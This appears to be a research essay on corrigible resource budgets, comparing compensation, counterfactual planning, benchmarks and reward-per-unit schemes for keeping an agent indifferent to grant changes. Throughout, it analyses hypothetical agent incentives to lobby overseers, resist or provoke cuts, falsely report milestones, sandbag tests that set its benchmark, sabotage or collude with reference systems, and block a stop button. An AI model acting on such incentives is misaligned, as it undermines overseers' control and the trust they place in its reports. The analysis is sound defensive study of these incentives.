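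The agent also fails to plan for increases. Suppose the overseer releases 5 units today and has promised 5 more tomorrow. An ordinary agent starts the slow plan and scores 1, while an agent that plans as though its grant will stay at 5 picks the quick plan and scores 0.6. The overseer can avoid this loss by treating the whole schedule of instalments as the grant, so that the agent plans as though both will arrive exactly as scheduled. The schedule should contain only amounts and dates. If it includes a rule that depends on what the agent does, such as 5 more units for reaching a milestone, the agent again has a reason to get the units by any means available, including falsely reporting the milestone.

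Ideal versions of the compensated agent and the planning agent behave identically, but errors affect them differently. A wrong estimate of what a change is worth gives the compensated agent a stake in its budget, whereas the planning agent needs no such estimate. If its planning model is inaccurate, it chooses worse plans but still considers no future in which its grant grows. Holtman points out that a learning agent can have this kind of indifference from the moment it is switched on, when it may still know little about its surroundings, because the indifference depends only on the agent's internal design. The planning agent also has no deduction that it could shrink by deliberately doing badly in tests.

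This approach requires an explicit planning model that designers can edit. Holtman thinks his method fits naturally into systems that already plan with one. In principle, designers could train any agent by rewarding it for choosing the same actions as the planner, but he warns that this might take impractically long. Most language-model agents have no separate planning model. An overseer can tell such an agent to assume that its budget is fixed, but the agent may not follow the instruction.

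### Planning with the grant that would have come anyway

An agent could prepare for cuts to its grant without having a reason to influence them if its planning model included only the changes that would happen whatever it did. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change its instructions, but one told to maximise the reward that will be there an hour from now can write its own. If the agent is told to maximise the reward that would have been there in an hour if nobody had switched it on, it can still tamper with the envelope, but tampering does not change what would have been inside.

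An agent with a frozen grant plans as though the grant were already settled, while an ordinary agent plans as though its actions could still change it. The remaining option is to evaluate plans under the grant the agent would have received if it had followed a default policy, which is a fixed way of behaving used as a reference.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this construction a policy counterfactual. Suppose the agent's reward depends on an event X that the agent can influence. The designers choose a default policy and make the reward depend instead on a new event, Y, which happens if X would have happened under that policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that Y is "unriggable", meaning that at every point its probability is the same whatever the agent goes on to do.

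For their concert robot, the default policy is to check everybody's ID. Under that policy, a guest gets a wristband only if old enough to drink. The reward for serving a guest therefore now depends on the guest's age, and handing out extra wristbands earns nothing. The robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. The default policy would score badly because the robot loses a point each time it asks for ID, but this doesn't matter because the robot never has to follow it.

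For a budget, X is a cut. If the overseer's finances are the cause, an agent that only did its work would face the cut with the same probability, q. The planning model therefore contains a grant of 5 with probability q and a grant of 10 otherwise, and the agent switches to the quick plan when q exceeds 0.4. Pleading with the overseer might save the real grant, but it cannot change the grant in the planning model, so the agent does not plead. This avoids the problem that a compensated agent cannot both respond to the odds of a cut and be indifferent to them. The compensated agent's total depends on the real cut, while this agent's total depends on the cut it would have faced if it had only done its work, whose odds it cannot change.

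Requiring a process to be unriggable is slightly too weak. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player whose colour depends on a coin toss. Before the toss, the player can arrange to be rewarded when the other colour wins. The chance that it ends up with a reward for white winning is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The player still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an agent on a budget might be unable to change how often large grants come, but able to arrange for one to arrive in the week when it needs it most. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, "uninfluenceable", under which the outcome depends only on facts about the environment. A policy counterfactual also has this property.

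### Grants that would have been made buy nothing

A reward function that somebody would have written can score an agent just as well as one that somebody did write, but an agent cannot spend units that it would have received. Suppose the overseer cuts the grant to 5 because the agent has done poor work, and the default policy would have kept all 10. The agent still plans with 10, starts the slow plan and runs out. If the overseer instead doubles the grant because the work is going well, the agent still plans with only 10 units and leaves the rest unused. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that their method does not suit people who want real control over the agent in the actual world, and an overseer who adjusts budgets as work proceeds wants that control.

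One solution is to start each round of planning from the real grant and use the default policy only to forecast later changes. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) provide the theory for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" if its desired state is hard to specify and manipulating it can easily cause harm. Their agent evaluates each action as if the delicate part took the values it would have had after a default action, while everything else responded normally.

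In a toy example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long way, but takes the short way if the person falls into the river for some other reason. Similarly, an indifferent agent should use a budget top-up if one arrives, but not act to obtain one.

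Farquhar and colleagues suggest filling in the delicate part by holding it at its present value, applying a rule for how it usually changes, or simulating a default policy from the present onwards. Here is how each would work in the two-plan example, compared with leaving out the cap.

| Later grants in the planning model | Plan with 10 units and a 90% chance of a cut | Plan with 5 units and no further change expected | What the overseer has to supply |
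|---|---|---|---|
| No limit at all | Slow | Slow, which runs out | Nothing |
| Today's grant | Slow | Quick | Nothing |
| Today's grant with the usual changes | Quick, if such cuts were common before | Quick | Records of past grants |
| What a default policy would receive from today on | Quick | Quick | A default policy and a model of how people respond to it |

Whichever method the designers use, the agent never expects its conduct to affect its grant. An overseer therefore cannot influence its behavior by promising more units or threatening a cut.

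Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent changes that the agent causes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system, treating users' preferences as delicate. The method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some. Budgets can drift too. Suppose a billing system adds 10 units whenever a balance falls below 2. An agent with a frozen grant spends its 10 units because they help with the task. This triggers a top-up, so it plans again with 20, spends those, and triggers another. The overseer has to supply all the extra units, even though the agent never tried to get them.

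### Who chooses the default policy?

The default policy determines how much money the agent plans with, so a poor choice of policy can do a lot of damage. Suppose the agent has 5 units and a request would bring 5 more with probability 0.7. If the default policy includes making the request, the planning model gives the agent a 70% chance of having 10 units, and the agent picks the slow plan, worth 0.7, over the quick plan, worth 0.6. But that chance is the same in the planning model whether or not the agent actually makes the request, so if asking takes any effort, the agent does not ask, the extra units never come, and the slow plan fails.

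Doing nothing is no better as a default, because most overseers would withdraw the grant from an idle agent. The agent would therefore plan for the loss of its funding even while it was working well. A more sensible default is to do the job in the ordinary way and never mention the budget. Someone other than the agent has to choose this default before work begins.

An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues shows why the choice of default policy matters. Their agent moves around a small grid and can ask its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The default policy is to walk to the mother, which makes her answer the correct one. In one version, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. An agent without the counterfactual asks the father, who is nearer, and expects a reward of 5.2, but by the mother's standard it earns only 2.45.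 The counterfactual agent asks the mother and earns 5.0. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. The method makes the agent keep to the standard set by the default policy, so the designers still have to choose the right default.

Someone also has to estimate what the default policy would have received. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot identify effects of this kind without further assumptions. Holtman meets the same problem in a design for a system that answers questions about the future. The system plans as though nobody ever reads its answer, but if people always read the answers, it has no data on what happens when they don't. One solution is to hide a few answers at random. An overseer could likewise run the default policy on a random sample of tasks and record the grants. This would give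 a decent estimate of the average grant for each type of task, but not of what the default policy would have received on a particular task.

Past grants to other agents would take less work to use, but if those agents lobbied, the records include what they gained by it. Using the agent's own record is riskier still, because if today's grant goes into the estimate for its next task, and the agent cares about that task, it has a reason to lobby today. The estimate is easiest when grants follow a published formula that does not depend on the agent's behaviour, because then the default policy would receive the same grant as the agent. It is harder when the overseer wants to improvise, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

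### Disbelieving in the cut

Designers can produce some of this behaviour without touching the planning model. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent will act as though an event were impossible if it receives the same fixed reward, c, whenever the event happens. They call this "effective disbelief". If a cut has probability q, the value of a plan is

q × c + (1 − q) × (expected score without a cut)

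The first term is the same for every plan, so the agent ranks plans by how well they do without a cut. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this to make the concert robot act as though a person will check every guest's ID, when a person checks only 1 in 100. The robot gets nothing for the other 99, so it judges everybody honestly.

The theorem requires an event that the agent cannot make more or less likely, and many budget cuts fail this condition. In the foreseen cut, setting c at 0.5 makes the agent choose the slow plan at every q, but a guarantee against the cut would still raise its expected total by 0.5q, so it has a reason to resist. If c were above 1, it would have a reason to provoke a cut. It has no stake in the cut only when c = 1, which is the total the compensatory reward would give it. Disbelief alone can therefore make the agent plan as though the cut could not happen without making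 it indifferent to whether the cut happens. Disbelief also leaves the agent with no reason to do anything useful with its remaining 5 units after a cut, because it receives c whatever it does.

### When the budget is a means to something else

An agent that plans as though its grant could not change may still have a reason to seek a larger one. Holtman calls this an indirect incentive. His stop-button agent has no direct reason to keep people from pressing the button, because the button does nothing in its planning model. But suppose its goal is to make paperclips, and it works out that it could get more by threatening people. The people in its planning model are more likely to give in if they cannot reach the button, so the agent blocks their access to it before threatening them.

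The input-terminal agent is indifferent to the signal that reaches its processor, but the terminal is still useful as a source of metal and spare parts for making paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying parts closer by, so that the agent never gains by travelling to the terminal to take it apart.

The most likely problem with budgets is that other people can see how large the agent's budget is and respond to it. Suppose a supplier gives priority to well-funded projects, which saves the agent the equivalent of 3 units. In the search task, a refused request leaves the agent with 9 units. If the overseer agrees, the agent still has only 9 units to spend in its planning model, but the supplier sees the larger figure, so the agent does as well as it would with 12. Its expected score from asking is (0.565 + 0.464) / 2 = 0.514, compared with 0.50 for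 not asking, so it asks for 10 units that it doesn't plan to spend.

People in the planning model may also respond to the agent's odd behaviour. Holtman simulated this with his car factory. When people in the planning model send the agent a new reward function, it keeps making petrol cars, because the old function stays in force in that model. They conclude that something has broken, and after three steps of unwanted petrol cars they disable the petrol line by force. The real agent therefore lobbied to delay the new reward function when each act of lobbying delayed the change by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step, but not at the levels he tried below or above that range. In the case of a budget, the agent in the planning model would keep spending from a grant of 10 after the overseer had cut it to 5. If the finance department in that model responded by suspending the agent's account, the real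 agent would have a reason to delay the cut.

The method of Farquhar and colleagues can handle both cases if the designers treat the ledger and the overseer's decision as delicate. Everyone in the planning model then responds to a ledger that the agent cannot change, so asking brings no priority from the supplier, and lobbying does not postpone a suspension. But the designers have to find every record and decision through which the grant has an effect. If the supplier actually goes by the overseer's approval email, and the designers did not treat that email as delicate, the agent will still ask for the 10 units.

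## Can an agent be scored against what its budget makes possible?

An agent with a budget of 20 units should do better than one with 10, and an overseer who grades the finished work can allow for that. For each budget, the overseer sets a benchmark, the score expected from an agent with that budget, and grades the agent by comparing its actual score with the benchmark. If a larger grant raises the agent's score and the benchmark together, the agent gains nothing from it. This method applies to the first grant as well as later changes, and the overseer doesn't have to edit the agent's model of the world.

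The comparison can be a ratio or a difference. If S is the agent's actual score and B(b) is the benchmark for its final grant, b, then

ratio mark = S / B(b)

difference mark = S − B(b)

Computer scientists judge algorithms in both ways. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) describes two research communities that study algorithms for making decisions as events unfold. One measures regret, which is the algorithm's cost minus the cost of the best single action in hindsight. The other measures the competitive ratio, which is the worst-case ratio of the algorithm's cost to the cost of the best sequence of actions in hindsight.

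Suppose the benchmark is V(b), the best expected score possible with a budget of b, and the agent always reaches it. The expected ratio of its score to the benchmark is then 1, and the expected difference is 0, whatever its budget. The agent still makes full use of its budget, because its choice of plan doesn't change the benchmark for that budget.

In the search task, an agent that searches without asking for more has an expected ratio of 1. If it asks and the overseer agrees, its grant is 20 but it has only 19 units left, so its ratio is 0.732 / 0.75 = 0.976. If the overseer refuses, the ratio is 0.464 / 0.50 = 0.928. The average is 0.952, so the agent does not ask. It also does not ask under the difference form, because asking has an expected mark of −0.027.

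The benchmark here has to be based on the grant, not on the balance left after the agent asks. Otherwise the comparison would not count the unit spent on asking, and the agent would lose nothing by it.

### When the agent falls short

Real agents rarely do as well as the best possible policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a less efficient agent needs 12 units instead of 10 for each 50% chance of success. With a budget of b units, it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^(b/12).

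| Budget | Benchmark | Clumsy agent's score | Ratio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.439 | 0.88 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.685 | 0.91 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.875 | 0.823 | 0.94 | 0.052 |

Under the ratio form, this agent wants more budget because its clumsiness matters less as success approaches certainty, but it wants it much less than an ordinary agent does. When its chance of success is 50%, the clumsy agent would spend only about 0.4 of a unit on asking for 10 more, while an ordinary agent would spend up to 4. The clumsy agent would spend a whole unit only if its chance of success were above about 86%.

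Under the difference form, the agent's shortfall is zero with no budget, peaks at 0.067 with about 16 units, and then shrinks. The agent therefore wants either a very small budget or a very large one. With 10 units, it would welcome a cut to 5 or an increase to 30, but it would resist an increase to 20.

The ratio form makes an agent indifferent only if the agent falls short of the benchmark by the same proportion at every budget, for example by always reaching 90% of it, while the difference form requires a shortfall of the same amount. There is no reason to expect either. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) measures how far rules for spending tokens fall short of the best available choice, and one rule fell short by 0.13 percentage points on one dataset and 3.39 on another.

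The gap can also grow with the budget. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) made two reasoning models use larger budgets by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to finish early. Accuracy rose a lot with the first extra tokens but fell beyond about 12,000 tokens. The benchmark V(b) never falls as b rises, so an agent that cannot stop early would drop further below it and prefer a smaller budget.

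### Wanting the matter settled

Even a perfect planner can fall short of the benchmark if it has to choose a plan before it knows its final grant. In the foreseen cut, the best possible score is 1 with 10 units and 0.6 with 5.

| Plan | Ratio if the grant stays at 10 | Ratio if the overseer cuts it to 5 | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 / 1 = 1 | 0 / 0.6 = 0 | 1 − q |
| Quick | 0.6 / 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.4q |

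At q = 0.5, the quick plan is better, with an expected ratio of 0.8. If the agent knew its final grant, it could choose the best plan for that grant and get a ratio of 1. So although it has no preference between a certain grant of 5 and a certain grant of 10, it would give up as much as 0.2 of its score to make either one certain. It has as much reason to press for an immediate cut as for a guarantee against one.

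Some of this is harmless. An agent that learns the overseer's decision before choosing a plan produces work worth 0.8 on average, compared with 0.6 for the better of the two plans chosen without knowing the decision, so the overseer also gains from giving early notice. But the agent can get the same ratio by forcing a decision as by learning one. Once it has committed to the quick plan, it prefers the cut, because its ratio is 1 with the cut and 0.6 without it, even though the finished work is worth 0.6 either way. It would let the value of the work drop from 0.6 to just over 0.48 if that made the cut certain.

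The difference form has the same problem, since certainty is again worth 0.2 to the agent at q = 0.5, but it leads the agent to choose better plans. The slow plan has the higher expected score until q reaches 0.4. Under the ratio form, the agent abandons the slow plan once q exceeds about 0.29, whereas under the difference form the agent switches at exactly 0.4. When the agent cannot change the odds, the expected benchmark is the same for every plan, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking.

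Research on deadlines gives some idea of how much it can help to know a budget in advance. A contract algorithm is a program that needs to be told beforehand how long it may run, and it may return nothing useful if stopped early. To prepare for a stop at an unknown time, a scheduler can run it repeatedly for 1, 2, 4 and then 8 units of time. If the stop comes just before the fourth run ends, almost 15 units have passed, and the longest finished run lasted only 4. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) explains that the usual measure compares this run with an ideal algorithm that knew the stopping time and spent all of it on a single run. This measure is the inverse of a ratio mark based on the final grant.

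With no information, no schedule can guarantee a ratio better than 4. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice*, examine what a forecast adds if the scheduler also keeps that guarantee in case the forecast is wrong. A correct prediction of the stopping time brings the ratio down to 2. Knowing only the probabilities of different stopping times brings it to about 2.77 in the worst case. But if the schedule relies on a single predicted time, a tiny error can push the ratio back to nearly 4. An agent marked in this way would want its deadline to be exact and unalterable, as well as early. (The ratios measure how long the finished run was, which may be a poor guide to the quality of its answer.)

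The problem also arises without deadlines. *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization* (Bernstein, Disser and Groß, 2017) considers plans that grow by one element at a time, and compares the plan at every size with the best possible plan of that size. In one example, a planner builds a network link by link. A single link carries very little, while a route of two links carries a full load, but only once both are in place. No building order is close to the best at both sizes, for the same reason that neither the slow plan nor the quick plan suits both grants. For a broad class of problems without such all-or-nothing projects, Bernstein and colleagues give a method that stays within a factor of about 2.618 of the best plan at every size. They also prove that no deterministic method can guarantee a factor of 2.18 or better for the whole class. So however well it plans, an agent that doesn't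 know its final grant will often be closer to the benchmark at some budgets than at others, and will prefer to end up with a budget where it is closer.

### The initial grant or the final one?

The overseer could avoid some of these effects by fixing the benchmark based on the initial grant. A later cut or top-up would then change the agent's score but not its benchmark. But this would restore the ordinary agent's incentive to seek top-ups. In the search task, asking has an expected score of 0.598, which is 1.196 when divided by the fixed benchmark of 0.50, compared with 1 for not asking.

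The agent is indifferent to the size of its initial grant only if it expects no later changes to its budget. If it starts with 20 units and can ask for 10 more on the same terms, its expected ratio from asking is 1.065. If it starts with 10, the expected ratio from asking is 1.196, so it has a reason to understate its needs at first and ask for more later. Scoring by the initial grant is reasonable when nothing can change the budget during the task, as in the experiments in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), where the agent's reward depends on its spending as a share of its starting budget.

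Scoring by the final grant removes the incentive to ask for more at the outset, but not once work is under way. Suppose a perfect searcher with a grant of 10 has spent 5 units and found nothing. Its chance of success with the other 5 is 0.293, so its expected ratio is 0.293 / 0.50 = 0.59. A top-up of 10 would leave it with 15 units and raise the expected ratio to 0.646 / 0.75 = 0.86, so it now has an incentive to seek the top-up. If it had already found the target, its ratio would be 1 / 0.50 = 2 with a grant of 10 and only 1.33 with a grant of 20, so it would have an incentive to avoid the top-up. These incentives cancel out only before the work begins, when the agent doesn't yet know which case it will be in. The difference form has the same fault.

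Allowing the agent to return unspent units makes the problem worse. An agent that succeeds will return its remaining units at once, because each returned unit lowers its benchmark. The overseer may welcome this, but the option to return units is worth more to an agent with a larger grant. Under the difference form, a success after t units earns 1 − V(t) and a failure earns −V(b). The expected mark is therefore V(b)²/2, which is 0.125 with 10 units and 0.281 with 20. Asking for more now raises the expected mark from 0.125 to 0.148, so the perfect searcher will ask for more.

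An overseer can fix the problem of mid-task changes by recalculating the benchmark whenever the grant changes, using everything then known about the task. The difference form then becomes the compensatory reward, and the agent ignores the odds of a cut when choosing a plan.

Another possibility is to base the benchmark on the odds when the agent chooses its plan. In the foreseen cut, it would be 1 − q or 0.6, whichever is higher, since that is the best expected score anyone could achieve without knowing the overseer's decision. A perfect planner then has an expected ratio of 1 at every q, so it has no reason to try to change q before choosing a plan. If it chooses the quick plan, it still has no reason to influence the cut afterward. But if it chooses the slow plan at q = 0.3, its ratio will be 1.43 without a cut and 0 with one, so it will resist the cut. The overseer also needs to know q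 at least as well as the agent does.

### Where the benchmark comes from

V(b) has a known formula for the search task but not for a real task. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a model's success rate as a property of the whole setup, including the budget, the kind of task, the information the model can see, the software around it and how it uses its tokens. Even the paper's large set of measurements does not give a full curve of accuracy against budget. An overseer therefore has to use a substitute for V(b).

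The choice of benchmark may matter more than whether the score is a ratio or a difference. Andrew and colleagues prove that, for the problems they study, no algorithm can keep its competitive ratio bounded over time while its average regret per round shrinks to zero. The conflict remains when they replace the competitive ratio with a difference, because regret still compares the algorithm with the best fixed action, while the competitive measure compares it with the best changing sequence of actions.

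One option is to score the agent against the theoretical optimum for its budget. The agent can't lower this benchmark by performing badly, but the overseer usually can't calculate it, and the agent will usually fall short of it by different amounts at different budgets. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) faced the first problem when training language models to reason, in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They divide a model's output into episodes, such as successive attempts at a problem. After each episode, they compare the model's chance of answering correctly with that of the best policy allowed the same number of episodes. The sum of these gaps is the cumulative regret. Because the best policy may not be available, they train the model with a bonus for progress, meaning the change in its chance of success from one episode to the next.

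This works well for its intended purpose, efficient reasoning. On mathematics problems it improved accuracy two to three times as much as training on correct answers alone, and the model used its tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently. But it would not make an agent indifferent to its budget, because the changes add up to the final chance of success minus the initial one. In the search task that difference is V(b), which an ordinary agent already maximises. Penalising cumulative regret would instead make an agent that sometimes falls short prefer fewer episodes, because no gap can be negative and so an extra episode can never reduce the total.

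Another system's performance is easier to measure. For example, Lamb and colleagues compare training methods by their average gap to the best method at each budget, and their training algorithm scores each attempt against a group average. Economists call the equivalent practice in firms relative performance evaluation. In the usual theory, as Magill and Quinzii (2006) explain it, an employer can use other workers' results to factor out a shock that affects everyone. If the others did well, conditions were probably good, so a worker's own good result is weaker evidence of effort. Here the size of the budget corresponds to the shock. Tice (2024), in *The Role of Common Risk in the Effectiveness of Explicit Relative Performance*, points out that the comparison depends on how much risk the peers share, so the reference system should have the same budget and a similar task.

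The agent may be able to influence this benchmark. In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, Gibbons and Murphy write that workers judged against their colleagues may be tempted to sabotage them, agree with them to work less hard, or apply for jobs where the colleagues are inept. An agent could overload a search tool that it shares with the reference system, and if the two are copies of the same model, both might hold back without communicating.

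A weak reference system also changes which budget the agent prefers. If the clumsy searcher sets the benchmark, a perfect searcher has a ratio of 1.14 with 10 units, 1.09 with 20 and 1.06 with 30, so it prefers the smallest budget. Even a benchmark that sounds demanding can be too weak. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a system that kept revising how it used its computing budget on programming problems did about as well overall as the best fixed setting chosen with hindsight, and at one budget it did better.

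If the benchmark for the clumsy searcher is its own usual success rate, 1 − 0.5^(b/12), its expected ratio is 1 at every budget, which seems to solve the problem of falling short. But the agent can now lower the benchmark by performing badly while the overseer is setting it. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, analyses the same problem in economic planning, where an enterprise has to weigh the reward for better results this year against the harder targets they lead to later.

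Suppose that the overseer tests a perfect searcher once with 20 units and can observe its success rate, although a single real test would show only a success or a failure. The agent deliberately aims for a rate of 0.50 instead of 0.75. Under the difference form, it loses 0.25 on the test and gains 0.25 on every later task with a grant of 20, so it has an incentive to do this if it expects at least two such tasks. If the test doesn't count towards its score, one is enough. An agent that cares only about its current task has no such incentive, unless that task comes with its own trial run.

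As with the compensatory reward, a poor result in a test with a large budget makes the agent want more resources again. The benchmark is now 0.50 whether the agent has 10 units or 20, so the expected ratio from asking for more in the search task is again 1.196.

The overseer can try to disguise the tests, or set the benchmark once and promise never to change it. The promise removes the incentive to hold back on later tasks, but not during the original tests. It also leaves the benchmark out of date if the agent improves. Once the clumsy searcher has become a perfect one, its old record is a weak benchmark, so it prefers small budgets, as it would with a weak reference system. If the overseer then raises the benchmark, the agent learns that doing better leads to harder targets.

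## Does dividing reward by the budget remove the wish for more?

A benchmark takes a lot of work because someone must estimate what a good agent would score at every budget. An overseer could avoid this by dividing the agent's score by the number of units in its budget, much as a firm might judge a department by its return on investment. An agent that doubles its budget then has to double its score to keep the same ratio.

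The overseer has to choose whether to divide reward by the grant or by the amount spent. Dividing by the grant penalizes the agent for every unit it holds, even unspent ones, while dividing by spending penalizes it only for the units it uses.

### Dividing by the grant

If the overseer divides by the grant, the best mark an agent can expect with a budget of b is V(b) / b. The agent is indifferent to b only if this number is the same at every budget, so V(b) has to be proportional to b. This is true for an agent that labels photographs from an endless pile at one unit per photograph, because it labels twice as many with twice the budget. But if the pile contains only 1,000 photographs, every unit beyond the thousandth lowers the mark.

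In the search task, each extra unit adds less than the one before, so the mark falls as the grant grows. The table compares this with a version in which the agent has to spend 5 units on preparation before it can search, so that V(b) = 1 − 0.5^((b − 5)/10) above 5 units and 0 below. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Grant | Score per unit, ordinary search | Score per unit, search with a start-up cost |
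|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0586 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0500 | 0.0293 |
| 15.5 | 0.0425 | 0.0334 |
| 20 | 0.0375 | 0.0323 |
| 40 | 0.0234 | 0.0228 |

In the ordinary search, the agent does best with almost no budget. If it can return units, it returns all but one, which gives it a mark of 0.067 and a 6.7% chance of finding anything. If it can't return them, it has a reason to get the overseer to take them away. To make a cut from 10 units to 5 certain, it would accept a drop in its chance of success after the cut from 29.3% to just over 25%. To avoid a top-up from 10 units to 20, it would accept a drop in its chance of success with 10 units from 50% to just over 37.5%.

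If a task uses up some units before it earns any reward, reward divided by budget peaks near 15.5 units, where one more unit adds as much reward as the average unit. An agent with 20 units therefore wants fewer, while one with 10 wants more. If asking uses 1 unit, the agent with 10 asks for another 10 whenever its chance of getting them is above about 74%. The overseer has given the agent a preferred budget size without choosing it, and that size changes from task to task.

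Dividing reward by the budget is unlikely to work much better on real tasks. On AISI's cyber-security tasks, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. A doubling that raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 50% cuts its success per token by more than a third.

The design does share one advantage with a benchmark, in that an agent still makes full use of a fixed grant it can't return.

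This stops working once the grant can change. In the foreseen cut, the slow plan with the full 10 units earns 1 / 10 = 0.10 per unit, while the quick plan after a cut to 5 earns 0.6 / 5 = 0.12. The agent therefore prefers the cut, although the overseer would get work worth 0.6 instead of 1. If the agent can provoke the cut, it will do so and use the quick plan, even if that lowers the value of its work to just over 0.5. If it can't influence the cut, it switches to the quick plan once the probability of a cut, q, exceeds 0.25, whereas an agent maximising its undivided score would switch only above 0.4.

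### Is there a better divisor?

Dividing by b may penalize large grants too heavily. In the ordinary search, it leads the agent to prefer a grant of almost nothing. The agent prefers about 18 units if the overseer divides by the square root of b instead, and about 31 if the overseer divides by the logarithm of b + 1.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, made a similar choice when training language models to reason. They give the model a bonus each time it becomes more certain of its next word while reasoning, provided that its final answer is correct. The total bonus would grow with the length of the reasoning, so they divide it by the logarithm of the length. They decided against dividing by the length itself because that would unfairly penalise hard problems that need long reasoning. The gentler divisor suits their aim of stopping the model from padding its answers, but indifference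 is a stricter requirement. If the overseer divides by g(b), the agent is indifferent only if V(b) is proportional to g(b), so whether a divisor works depends on what shapes V can have.

Dolgov and Durfee (2011), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, prove that it can have any shape that never falls. They study agents that need equipment to act, and value a bundle of equipment by what the best policy can achieve with it. (The "MDP" in their title is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of choosing actions one after another under uncertainty.)

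The running example is a delivery agent that can pay 2 for a truck, 3 for a forklift and 4 for a mechanic. With a truck it can deliver furniture, and with a truck and a forklift it can deliver appliances, which pays better. If the truck starts in working order, money beyond 2 adds nothing until the agent has 5 and can afford the forklift, and money beyond 5 adds nothing. If the truck starts broken, money is worthless until the agent has 6, enough to buy the truck and pay the mechanic to repair it. In both cases V rises in steps, but the steps occur at different budgets.

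They prove that if you assign a value to every bundle, and never value a bundle below a smaller one it contains, some decision problem gives the bundles exactly those values. The proof constructs such a problem. With a single resource, it amounts to a ladder on which each higher rung requires one more unit. The agent can stop on any rung and receive the value assigned to the number of units that rung requires. With b units, it climbs to rung b and stops there, because no lower rung has a higher value.

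The theorem covers resources that the agent doesn't use up, such as trucks. For resources that it does use up, Dolgov and Durfee point out that the value of a bundle is ambiguous, because the agent can't be sure how much a policy will use. V(b) is unambiguous because it counts only policies that never spend more than b. The ladder then works for tokens or money too, if each step up uses one unit.

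Therefore, no divisor that depends only on b can work for every task. In a task where 5 units achieve as much as 10, the divisor must be the same at both budgets, but in a task where 10 units achieve twice as much as 5, it must be twice as large at 10. The theorem also shows that the curves of real decision problems need not all belong to some convenient family. The only divisors that work for a given task are V(b) and its multiples, and V(b) is the benchmark the overseer was trying to avoid estimating.

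### Dividing by what the agent spends

Suppose the overseer divides the agent's average score by the average number of units it spends. Holding a large grant no longer lowers the mark, so the agent has no reason to return units or provoke a cut. But it may leave units unused. With a grant of 10, it picks the quick plan, which earns 0.12 per unit spent, over the slow plan, which earns 0.10. The quick plan scores 0.6 and leaves 5 units idle. If the agent could also make a wild guess that used half a unit and scored 0.1, it would prefer the guess, which earns 0.2 per unit.

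A result from fractional programming, the branch of mathematics that deals with maximising ratios, explains what such an agent is doing. Werner Dinkelbach published it in 1967, and Ma, Liu and Xia (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, restate and prove it. Let f be a plan's expected score, g its expected spending, which must be positive, and κ* the highest ratio of f to g that any available plan achieves. Then the plans that maximise f / g are exactly those that maximise

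f − κ* × g

No plan has a ratio above κ*, so f − κ* × g is never above zero. It equals zero only for plans that achieve the best ratio.

So an agent that maximises its score per unit spent behaves as though it were buying each unit at a price of κ*. The overseer doesn't know this price in advance, because it depends on the best plan, but Dinkelbach's method finds it in rounds. Start with a price of 0, find the best plan at that price, set the new price to that plan's ratio, and repeat until the price stops changing. For the slow and quick plans it goes like this:

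| Round | Price per unit | Slow plan, after paying | Quick plan, after paying | Ratio of the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.12 |

*Optimal Nudging* (2015) applies the same equivalence to policies that act over time. At each step, the agent receives its usual reward minus a fixed constant times the amount of resources the step uses.

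A buyer still benefits from being allowed to buy more whenever the goods are worth more than their price. Take the search that requires 5 units of preparation, and suppose the agent stops as soon as it finds its target. With a grant of 10, it succeeds 29% of the time and spends 9.2 units on average, so its mark, the chance of success per unit spent, is 0.032. With a grant of 20, it succeeds 65% of the time and spends 14.3 units, which raises the mark to 0.045. The preparation takes the same 5 units in both cases, but is more likely to lead to success when the grant is larger. The mark therefore rises with every extra unit granted and no longer peaks at 15.5. If an agent with a grant of 10 can spend 1 unit to request 10 more, with an even chance of being granted them, it will make the request because doing so raises its mark from 0.032 to 0.035.

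Without the start-up cost, the agent is indifferent to its budget. Its chance of finding the target with its next unit is the same however long it has been searching, so every grant gives the same mark, 0.0693 per unit spent. Asking for more would use up a unit without finding anything, so the agent doesn't ask. But it also has no reason to keep working, because searching with one unit and then giving up earns the same mark as searching with all 20.

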